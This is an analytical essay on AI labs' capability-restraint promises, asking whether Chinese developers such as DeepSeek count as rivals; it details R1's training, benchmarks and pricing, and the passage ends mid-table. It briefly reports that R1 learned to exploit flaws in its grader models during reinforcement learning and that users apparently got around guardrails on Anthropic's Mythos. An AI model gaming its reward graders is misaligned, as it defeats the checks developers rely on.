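# Whether Chinese AI labs count as rivals when a Western lab promises only to match the frontier

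## Restraint rules and the question of who is a rival

A restraint rule is a formal or informal promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to limit what it trains or releases based on what other developers have done. The best-known example concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some people who spoke with its leaders in 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would not release a model stronger than the best one its competitors had already released. The leading competitors were then American or British, but Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier. The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, raised the question of whether Chinese labs count among the rivals a lab may match. Accounts of the promise leave this unresolved.

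### Why a developer might hold back

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the dilemma that makes such a rule attractive. Large models differ in kind from small ones, some safety techniques work only on large models, and the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Researchers who want to study these techniques and problems therefore need strong models. But a company that builds and sells strong models may speed up the technology it worries about. If it is too cautious, its researchers will be working on systems far behind everyone else's.

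A lab with nothing competitive to sell will also struggle to pay for training runs as they grow more expensive. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that a leading model at the time cost on the order of a hundred million dollars. His host asked about training runs that might cost ten billion dollars in two or three years.

A lab can try to avoid making other companies hurry by staying a short distance behind the frontier. It trains strong models, sells something good enough to fund its research, and lets others take each step forward first. Whether this works depends on why other companies hurry. A follower does little harm if they are reacting to a competitor's new best model, but it does more if they are reacting to another competitor close behind them.

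### Capability rules and safeguard rules

Restraint can mean two different promises. A capability rule limits how strong a released model may be. A safeguard rule holds back a release until the lab has put in place refusals, filters, security against theft, and other measures that make a model harder to misuse or lose control of.

A mediocre model with no filters can satisfy a capability rule but break a safeguard rule, and a record-breaking model with excellent security can do the reverse. A competitor's launch can also change what a capability rule allows. A lab may have to hold back a model on Monday and be free to release the same model on Tuesday because another company launched a better one overnight. Under a safeguard rule, the competitor's launch makes no difference, except through special clauses that cover what happens when others release dangerous models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI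 have written such clauses.

Anthropic's 2023 document has traces of both a capability rule and a safeguard rule. According to the document, the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed, as a lab under a capability rule would. In the same document, Anthropic announced a plan to develop models past certain capability thresholds only if safety standards can be met, which is a safeguard rule in outline. The company published the full version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the other companies had followed with their own policies within a few months.

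Safeguard rules also have a weakness, because safeguards fail. In 2026 Anthropic cautiously rolled out Mythos and Fable, models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* found the caution justified, but noted that users had apparently got around the guardrails shortly after the release.

### The "second-best models" account

The capability rule that people attribute to Anthropic rests mostly on two people's memories. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. As Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research, but release only "second-best" models to the public. It would wait for another company to release something better, and then catch up.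 Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 could take in unusually long texts but was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away with a similar understanding. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about that model, Amodei gave him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The post adds that this was the general feeling around Anthropic in 2022, though never a hard public commitment. Moskovitz's words survive in other people's quotations, and one person who saw his original post says it was later taken down.

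Gwern remembered a promise to stay "second-best", which read strictly means staying behind the leader. The promise Moskovitz remembered, to "not meaningfully advance" the frontier, leaves room to match the leader or even move slightly ahead. A model slightly better than anything else on the market would therefore break the first promise but may well keep the second.

Other people remember no promise. One Anthropic employee, recalling the time before they joined, described a strategy of thinking carefully about when to release, and said they had never taken it to rule out advancing the state of the art. Other employees reportedly said that holding back was a working priority in the early years but not a policy.

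Amodei's public statements are weaker than either memory. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast from March 2022, he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations were building. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art." He was talking about the size of models in training as much as about releases, and a model can be reasonably close to the state of the art while ahead of it or behind it. By August 2023 his emphasis had shifted. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, and that once it had happened the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier." The first claim sounds as though he had tried not to go first, but he did not promise never to.

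A leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Critics thought this flatly contradicted what Moskovitz had understood. Gwern disagreed, because a company can train the best model in the world and still sell the public a lesser one. That is logically sound, but it is a lot to expect investors to put up billions for a product that its maker had resolved to keep behind the competition.

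### The dispute over Claude 3

The question became pressing in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 family and announced that its largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. People who had relied on the supposed promise felt misled. Some argued that either Opus led the field and Anthropic had gone back on what it had let people believe, or Opus did not lead and the marketing was false.

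The benchmark figures did not settle whether Opus had moved the frontier. Anthropic's table mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI had since released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on every benchmark where readers could find scores for both. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer Turbo model. On an independent test of 267 word puzzles, Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Opus seemed to have set a new record on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a Turbo score for comparison. One commenter had defended the release because of the benchmarks, but after using Opus for a day, he or she found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics and decided that it had moved the frontier a little. Anyone who wants to enforce a capability rule will constantly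 face evidence this incomplete and conflicting.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on other grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices in an enormous market. When several products are comparable, investors cannot tell who will win, so they split their money, and they can expect stiffer competition later. On this view, a strong second lab slows the race somewhat. Another forum writer feared that pressure from Claude 3 would tempt OpenAI to skimp on safety testing for its next model. The defence may be right about the economics, but that bears on whether the release was wise, not on whether Anthropic had promised not to make it.

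One person who asked Anthropic directly says the company replied that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it at launch. If this second-hand account is accurate, it establishes what the policy was in 2024, but not what Amodei told people in 2022. Later launches are broadly consistent with the reply. In June 2024, *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up* (Goldman, 2024) reported the company's claim that its newest Claude surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4o. By May 2025, *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025) credited Anthropic with an edge over both OpenAI and Google.

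A few well-placed people remember the matching rule, but the company reportedly disowns it and has plainly not followed it in its recent releases. The rule is still worth stating properly, because another lab could adopt it and the argument about China depends on how it works.

### The rule stated exactly

Call the developers whose releases a lab may match its rival set, R. Let C(R) be the capability of the best model that any member of R has publicly released so far. The lab may release a model m only if

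capability of m ≤ C(R).

C(R) is the ceiling. Now add one more developer, d, to the set. The new ceiling is whichever is larger, the old one or the capability of d's own best public model:

C(R with d added) = max( C(R), C(d) ).

The larger of two numbers cannot be smaller than either of them, so adding a rival never lowers the ceiling. It raises the ceiling only if d's best model beats everything the existing rivals have released. Suppose the best model from the current set scores 100 on some scale. Adding a developer whose best model scores 85 changes nothing, and the lab may still release up to 100. Adding one whose best model scores 104 lets the lab go to 104. (Gwern's stricter version replaces ≤ with <, and the result is the same.)

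Counting d changes when the lab has permission to reach a given level only if d reaches that level before anyone already in the set. If d gets there three months before any of them, the lab gets permission three months earlier.

A single score is a simplification, because models that trail overall can lead at mathematics or writing code. If the lab applies the rule separately to each kind of task, a newcomer can raise the ceiling for mathematics without raising any other. The choice of scale therefore helps set the lab's ceilings, which people usually expect to depend on the choice of rivals.

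Two people who disagree about whether Chinese labs are rivals can therefore still give a Western lab the same advice under this rule, as long as no Chinese lab leads on anything the rule measures.

### Which labs, and by what test

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and models. Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. All four have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

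The promise, as reported, does not specify whether Chinese labs count. In Gwern's version, Anthropic waits for "someone else" to move first, which taken literally could mean anybody. Probably neither party to the conversation was thinking of Chinese labs. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer tried in March 2022 to list the other labs aiming at general intelligence, he named DeepMind and OpenAI. Over a year later, Amodei still judged the United States "substantially ahead" of China, though he added that Chinese developers were trying very hard to catch up. With a gap like that, the promise would have set the same limit on Anthropic whether or not Chinese labs counted.

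If the promise doesn't say who counts as a rival, several tests could decide it. Under a market test, another developer is a rival if it competes for the same customers, investors and staff. This test suits a lab that matches the frontier to stay in business, and it can include a company that gives its models away, since free models take customers too. A capability test counts whoever has the best public model, whether or not they compete in the same market. It is probably closest to the literal meaning of the promise as Gwern told it.

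A developer's nationality can be a reason to exclude it as a rival or to include it. One person might count only developers in the lab's own country, because they see the promise as an understanding among domestic labs. Another might think a foreign competitor counts more than any domestic one, because falling behind it has consequences for national security that falling behind OpenAI does not. A narrower test, based on shared rules, is whether the other developer answers to the same laws or has made similar commitments, so that it could return the restraint and somebody could check that it had.

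The final test, based on danger, is whether the other developer's release has already made a harmful ability available, so that matching it would add little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The result depends heavily on safeguards and on whether the weights are open, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This test may count a lab as a rival even if it has no Western customers and doesn't top any ranking, and may count it for one dangerous ability but not another.

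## What DeepSeek-R1 matched, and what matching it would have allowed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. People could use it on the company's website, pay to call it from their own software, or download its parameters. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as on par with o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model (one that thinks at length before answering). OpenAI had launched a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December.

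R1 roughly matched the capability of o1, which was already on the market, so counting DeepSeek as a rival would barely change how capable a model the matching rule allows. But R1 also came with open weights, a very low price and a published training method, and o1 had none of these.

### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

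Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe what DeepSeek did next. They first made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. They gave it questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scored each answer against the others in its group:

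A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets about +3.9, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. GRPO also saves a lot of memory and computing because it doesn't need the second model that PPO, an older method, uses to estimate how well an answer is going, which is similar in size to the model being trained.

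During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly on writing and general questions.

To fix this, the team collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a readable style, and the team fine-tuned V3's base model on the results. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. They then used the new model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and fine-tuned the base model on both sets. The last round of reinforcement learning mixed questions that had checkable answers with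 general requests, and other models graded the responses to the general requests for helpfulness and safety. The team used these graders only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 learned to exploit flaws in their grading if training went on longer.

Training R1 was cheap once V3 existed. The team later reported that it took 147,000 H800 GPU hours and cost $294,000. Before DeepSeek gave a figure, *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated about $1 million. Epoch AI also checked V3's reported cost against the size of the model and its training data, and found it plausible.

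### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with o1 and several other models. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because they had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. These are the main results, in per cent except for the Codeforces ratings:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
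| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 | 717 | 759 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 | 16.0 |
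| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

Epoch AI counted 11 results on which both R1 and o1 had scores, with o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are the same Codeforces test, reported as a rating and as a percentile, so counting it once gives each model five wins. But o1 leads by 17 points on factual recall and by 8 on editing code, while R1's largest lead is 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because a lab publishing scores for its own model can choose the tests.

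R1 improved greatly on V3 in competition mathematics and programming but only modestly in practical software work. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because each attempt takes so long to check. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

Ordinary users found R1 and o1 about equally good. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking adjusts for the answers' length and formatting, which can sway voters.

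### Amodei's assessment

R1 did not much impress Amodei. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote later that month, he said that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. He thought V3 was the real innovation and should have attracted attention a month earlier. It came close to the best American models on some important tasks and cost far less to train. He credited clever engineering, especially in how V3 stores its working memory of a text and uses only a small part of the network for each token.

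Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. His main comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier and which still led V3 on many tests. He runs a competitor, and some of those tests were Anthropic's own. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also used V3 to estimate DeepSeek's lag and got a similar figure, about six months.

The lag was shorter for reasoning models. R1 came a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1. Amodei argued that labs had only just started using reinforcement learning this way, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. He said any company with a strong base model could therefore catch up for very little money. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as the leading labs scaled up to spending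 hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

He also thought V3's low cost was unremarkable. By his guess, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were not quite a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than either. Amodei put it behind by a factor of about two, meaning that the American labs could have trained a model of V3's quality for about half what they spent. The two factors multiply:

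(3 to 4, for the passage of time) × (2, for lower quality) = 6 to 8 times cheaper.

Amodei took the upper end and said a model eight times cheaper would be "on trend". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $40 million, it cost roughly 4 to 7 times as much as V3. That is less than eight times, so V3 was on trend at best, as he said.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei cited a published 2020 estimate from his own team of 1.68-fold a year, which covers only better algorithms. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper than the American models, so it beat the trend, perhaps by a factor of two. Amodei thought progress had sped up a lot since 2020. He noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. Prices also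 depend on profit margins, but the comparison makes fourfold look reasonable.

He did not address reports that DeepSeek had trained on Western models' outputs, and he accepted the company's account of its training without question.

### Four frontiers

The matching rule needs a frontier to measure against. R1 gives different results for overall capability, open weights, price and published method.

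On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, o1 scores 140.6, while even an improved version of R1 from May 2025 scores only 139.6. A lab that added DeepSeek to its rival set in January 2025 would therefore have had the same ceiling on overall capability as before.

A lab that applied the rule to each benchmark separately would have been allowed slightly higher scores on some of them. R1 beat o1 on the AIME by 0.6 percentage points, which is about a tenth of one question on a 15-question exam. On SWE-bench Verified it beat o1 by 0.3 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already beaten both. A lab is unlikely to decide whether to release a model based on differences this small, especially when DeepSeek tested R1 and OpenAI tested o1.

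With open-weight models, a lab might promise to go no further than the best model whose weights are already public. Two of the strongest Western open-weight models in January 2025 were Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2, which score 128.1 and 128.5 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V3 had already reached 132.3, and R1 scored well above V3 on nearly every test in the table. Counting DeepSeek as a rival would therefore have let Meta or Mistral publish a much stronger model than matching each other would have allowed.

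*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Including only Chinese open models from July 2024 on hardly changes the results. Not counting Chinese labs as rivals would thus exclude most of the open-weight frontier.

DeepSeek also released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions, and explicitly allowed them to train other models on its outputs. It released six smaller models trained on R1's reasoning as well, and rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini. A Western lab that matched this release would have done something much harder to reverse than selling access to o1. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that further training could remove R1's protections against misuse.

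A promise about price would set a minimum rather than a maximum. The lab would agree not to sell a given level of ability for less than its cheapest rival does, perhaps because it fears starting a price war or putting dangerous abilities within everyone's reach. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A lab selling o1-level reasoning for $15 on the day R1 came out would have undercut o1 by three quarters but still charged nearly seven times DeepSeek's price. The promise would have allowed the $15 price only if DeepSeek counted as a rival.

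Epoch AI thought that most of the price difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin rather than from any great efficiency in R1. If so, an American lab could have cut its prices substantially without new technology. And if Amodei was right that American costs were falling on the same curve, a lab that refused to count DeepSeek as a rival would probably not have waited long for an American company to lower the price floor.

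The last frontier is what labs have published about their methods. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 kept improving as OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This was valuable to other labs because it showed that the approach worked. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training data, and it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. It gave "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

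DeepSeek published R1's training algorithm, rewards, number of steps, dataset sizes and order of stages. It also showed users R1's full reasoning. Epoch AI pointed out that a modest amount of fine-tuning on such reasoning can turn a good base model into a competent reasoner, and suspected that this was why OpenAI hid its own models' reasoning. If DeepSeek counted as a rival, a promise to publish no more about methods than rivals did would have restricted a lab very little after 20 January.

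### A lab without a reasoning model

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, listed OpenAI, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as developers that already had one. Among the big model families, only Mistral's and Meta's still lacked one.

If Anthropic had been following the matching rule, it could have built a reasoning model without waiting for R1, because the rule covers only releases. In his essay, Amodei named Anthropic among the companies that had already found that this kind of training worked.

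A lab following the rule also wouldn't have needed R1 to release a reasoning model. The preview of o1 scores 134.6 on Epoch AI's index, so the rule would have allowed a reasoning model up to that level from September 2024, and one up to o1's 140.6 from December. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 139.1 with 64,000 thinking tokens. If it had been released on 19 January, the day before R1 came out, it would have satisfied even Gwern's "second-best" version of the rule.

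On software engineering alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have broken the rule whether or not DeepSeek counted. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) called the model's result on SWE-bench Verified state of the art. Claude solved 63.7% of the problems Anthropic was able to run. DeepSeek's table lists 48.9% for o1 and 49.2% for R1. The testing setups differed, so the exact gap is uncertain, but counting DeepSeek would have raised the ceiling by only 0.3 points, and Claude scored more than 14 points above both models.

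R1 could have made a difference to one feature of Claude, the extended thinking that Anthropic let users see. OpenAI had refused to show users o1's thinking, so a lab with a rule about disclosing reasoning could have cited DeepSeek as a precedent but not OpenAI.

Every lab could also learn from R1 how to make a reasoning model and how little it might cost. That may well have helped some companies move faster, but a restraint rule governs what a lab is allowed to build, and OpenAI had already released a reasoning model that others could match under the rule.

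### The same history without o1

OpenAI reached R1's capabilities first with o1, so the events of January 2025 don't test whether a lab should follow a Chinese developer to a new capability. A test would need a hypothetical in which o1, o1-preview and o1-mini didn't exist. R1 might then never have existed either, given how closely it followed o1. But DeepSeek had developed GRPO in earlier work, and it is conceivable that the company would have reached the same capabilities alone.

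The reasoning models from Google and xAI also came after o1, so a fair version of the experiment should probably remove them too. If they stay, a Western lab still gets permission from another Western lab's release within four weeks of R1, since xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February.

With all of these excluded, the best Western score on the AIME in DeepSeek's table is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0%. Anthropic's ceiling would have been GPT-4o's 9.3%, because a lab's own models don't count as its rivals. Counting DeepSeek raises the ceiling to 79.8% on the AIME, and from a rating of 759 to 2029 in competitive programming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still ahead of R1 at fixing real software, and GPT-4o was ahead at recalling facts, so a lab that applied the rule to each task separately would have gained permission to build a model that was much better at mathematics but no better at recalling facts.

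The lab might have had to decide even before January, because DeepSeek had already put out R1-lite-preview. *Reasoning Revealed* described it as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. Users could try it only on DeepSeek's website, with a limit of 50 messages a day, and could not yet download it. The lab would have had to judge whether such a limited preview counts as a public release.

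In this altered history, someone who counts Chinese labs as rivals would let a Western lab release a reasoning model immediately, while someone who doesn't would have it wait, perhaps for a long time. In the real January 2025, both would have given the same advice about capability, so we can't infer much from their views on R1 about whether they would follow a Chinese lab into something new. They would have disagreed about cutting prices, publishing weights and explaining methods, because DeepSeek had gone first in those areas.

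## The view that national competition licenses matching

If a Chinese lab were the first to reach a dangerous new capability, someone who sees AI as a contest between countries would think it perverse for a Western lab to hold back until another Western company caught up. On this view, DeepSeek counts as a rival because of who governs it, even if it never wins an American customer.

Amodei has made the fullest case for seeing AI as a national competition, though he hasn't used it to defend a matching rule. In an essay written just after R1 came out, he argued that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail." That December, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, advised a Senate subcommittee on how to maintain "as large of a lead as possible." Anthropic's *2028*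 (2026), a policy paper from May, set a target lead of 12 to 24 months.

It takes four claims to turn these statements into permission to match:

1. Chinese labs can build AI powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. Their government would use it badly.
3. They would carry on if Western labs held back.
4. A lab that has promised restraint may therefore at least keep level with them.

Amodei and his company have argued for all of these except the last.

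### Whether Chinese labs can get there

In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips, and thought the balance of power would depend on whether China got them too. If China did, both countries would have AI that rapidly advanced science and technology. If it didn't, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might use it to build better systems and stay ahead.

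He didn't doubt the talent of Chinese researchers, or even the equipment they had at that point. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many.

Anthropic's paper gives a more concrete example of the danger. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

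But Anthropic doesn't think Chinese labs could keep up unaided. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close by smuggling in American chips, using them remotely in data centres in Southeast Asia, and distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs). US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. So Anthropic thinks Chinese labs can reach dangerous capability mainly if the US government leaves these routes open. That is a good argument for closing them, but a weaker reason for a Western lab to expect Chinese labs to reach any capability first, because a lab that depends on copying American models will usually reach it later.

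Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) objected that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American labs, so scarcity was not the main cause of its inventions. Anthropic's paper adds that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Better algorithms also help whoever has more chips. If both countries adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, a country with eleven times as much computing power still has eleven times as much. The objection shows that Chinese labs can keep improving despite a chip shortage, but not that they will catch up.

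Theft is a more serious problem for the argument. If it is easy, an American lab that pushes ahead may simply be building a model that China will also use. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of the essay, expected China to be able to steal the first superhuman models almost immediately, though it might lack the chips to run them at scale. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that keeping the best models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from the US government and from the models themselves. He described Anthropic's own security at the time as "relatively ordinary" for a technology company.

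### What Beijing would do with it

Amodei objects to the Chinese government. He described DeepSeek's staff as curious researchers who "just want to make useful technology" but are "beholden to an authoritarian government." He told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had liberalised over the past 10 or 15 years. Anthropic applies the same idea to its customers. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve any company, wherever it is located, that is majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions.

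One fear is that AI could make repression easier. Anthropic's paper argues that dictatorships have always needed people to watch and police their populations, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

The other argument is about war. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This is an analogy rather than an estimate, but it explains why he treats a gap of a year or two as a matter of national survival.

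*The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." The essay also concedes that the people most likely to suffer from Chinese AI repression are the Chinese themselves. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses this concession to argue that a country's authoritarianism concerns how it treats its own citizens and doesn't make it a threat to anyone else.

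Repression in Xinjiang is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat the United States, but the military argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic also cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls, but thought the United States was presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei partly accepts the worry about abuses at home. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop the US government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance.

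The case for matching only requires that a capability would be worse in Chinese hands alone than in both Chinese and Western hands. Someone who distrusts both governments could accept that for cyberdefence or military planning. The claim is much less plausible for help with making a pathogen, because a second model gives terrorists another place to ask and does little to protect anyone.

### Whether Chinese labs would carry on regardless

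In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable."

He had explained the reasoning to ChinaTalk a year earlier. Western companies can coordinate because one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and each then knows that the others must comply. No law can bind both the United States and China, which he described as being in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He thought treaties might make things 10% safer and were worth having for that. He thought only a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilisation might persuade both governments to stop. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their top priority.

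By December 2026 Amodei was more open to a halt. He said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He put the chances at "very low" but said "we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He also doubted that an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation among the measures he preferred.

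Amodei's own arguments suggest this pessimism is a little overdone. He thinks export controls can work because large stocks of chips are hard to hide. A country might conceal $1 billion worth, he wrote, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion, and a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle. The difficulty of hiding chips would also help inspectors verify a freeze. They would need access to sites inside China, which export controls don't require, and Beijing might refuse, but diplomats could work on that obstacle. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei's January essay didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down in case it became necessary.

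The allegation that Chinese labs distill American models also weakens the claim that restraint would achieve nothing. If Chinese labs keep pace partly by copying those models, they will have less to copy when American labs hold back, and might continue more slowly. That delay should matter to a lab that holds back, because if a rival takes two extra years to reach a dangerous capability, everyone has two extra years to prepare.

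### Why matching is not enough

Even if all three premises are true, they don't support a matching rule. When a Chinese model is ahead, matching it only brings the two countries level.

Amodei thinks parity between the two countries is dangerous. He told ChinaTalk that if they were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would stop them. In his January 2025 essay, he argued that China might turn parity in AI into a commanding lead because it could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses and has a larger industrial base. Anthropic's paper also warns that a close race would tempt companies to skimp on safety before a release and make governments reluctant to regulate.

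What the argument calls for is a margin. Write C(US) for the best American model, C(China) for the best Chinese one, and g for the lead the country needs. The national aim is then

C(US) ≥ C(China) + g.

This is a minimum for the country, whereas the matching rule sets a maximum for a lab. Here is what each implies when g is 10 points and the best Chinese model scores 104:

| Best model from another American lab | Ceiling without Chinese labs | Ceiling with Chinese labs | Score the national aim requires from this lab |
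|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 120 | None |
| 108 | 108 | 108 | 114, unless another American lab gets there |
| 100 | 100 | 104 | 114, unless another American lab gets there |

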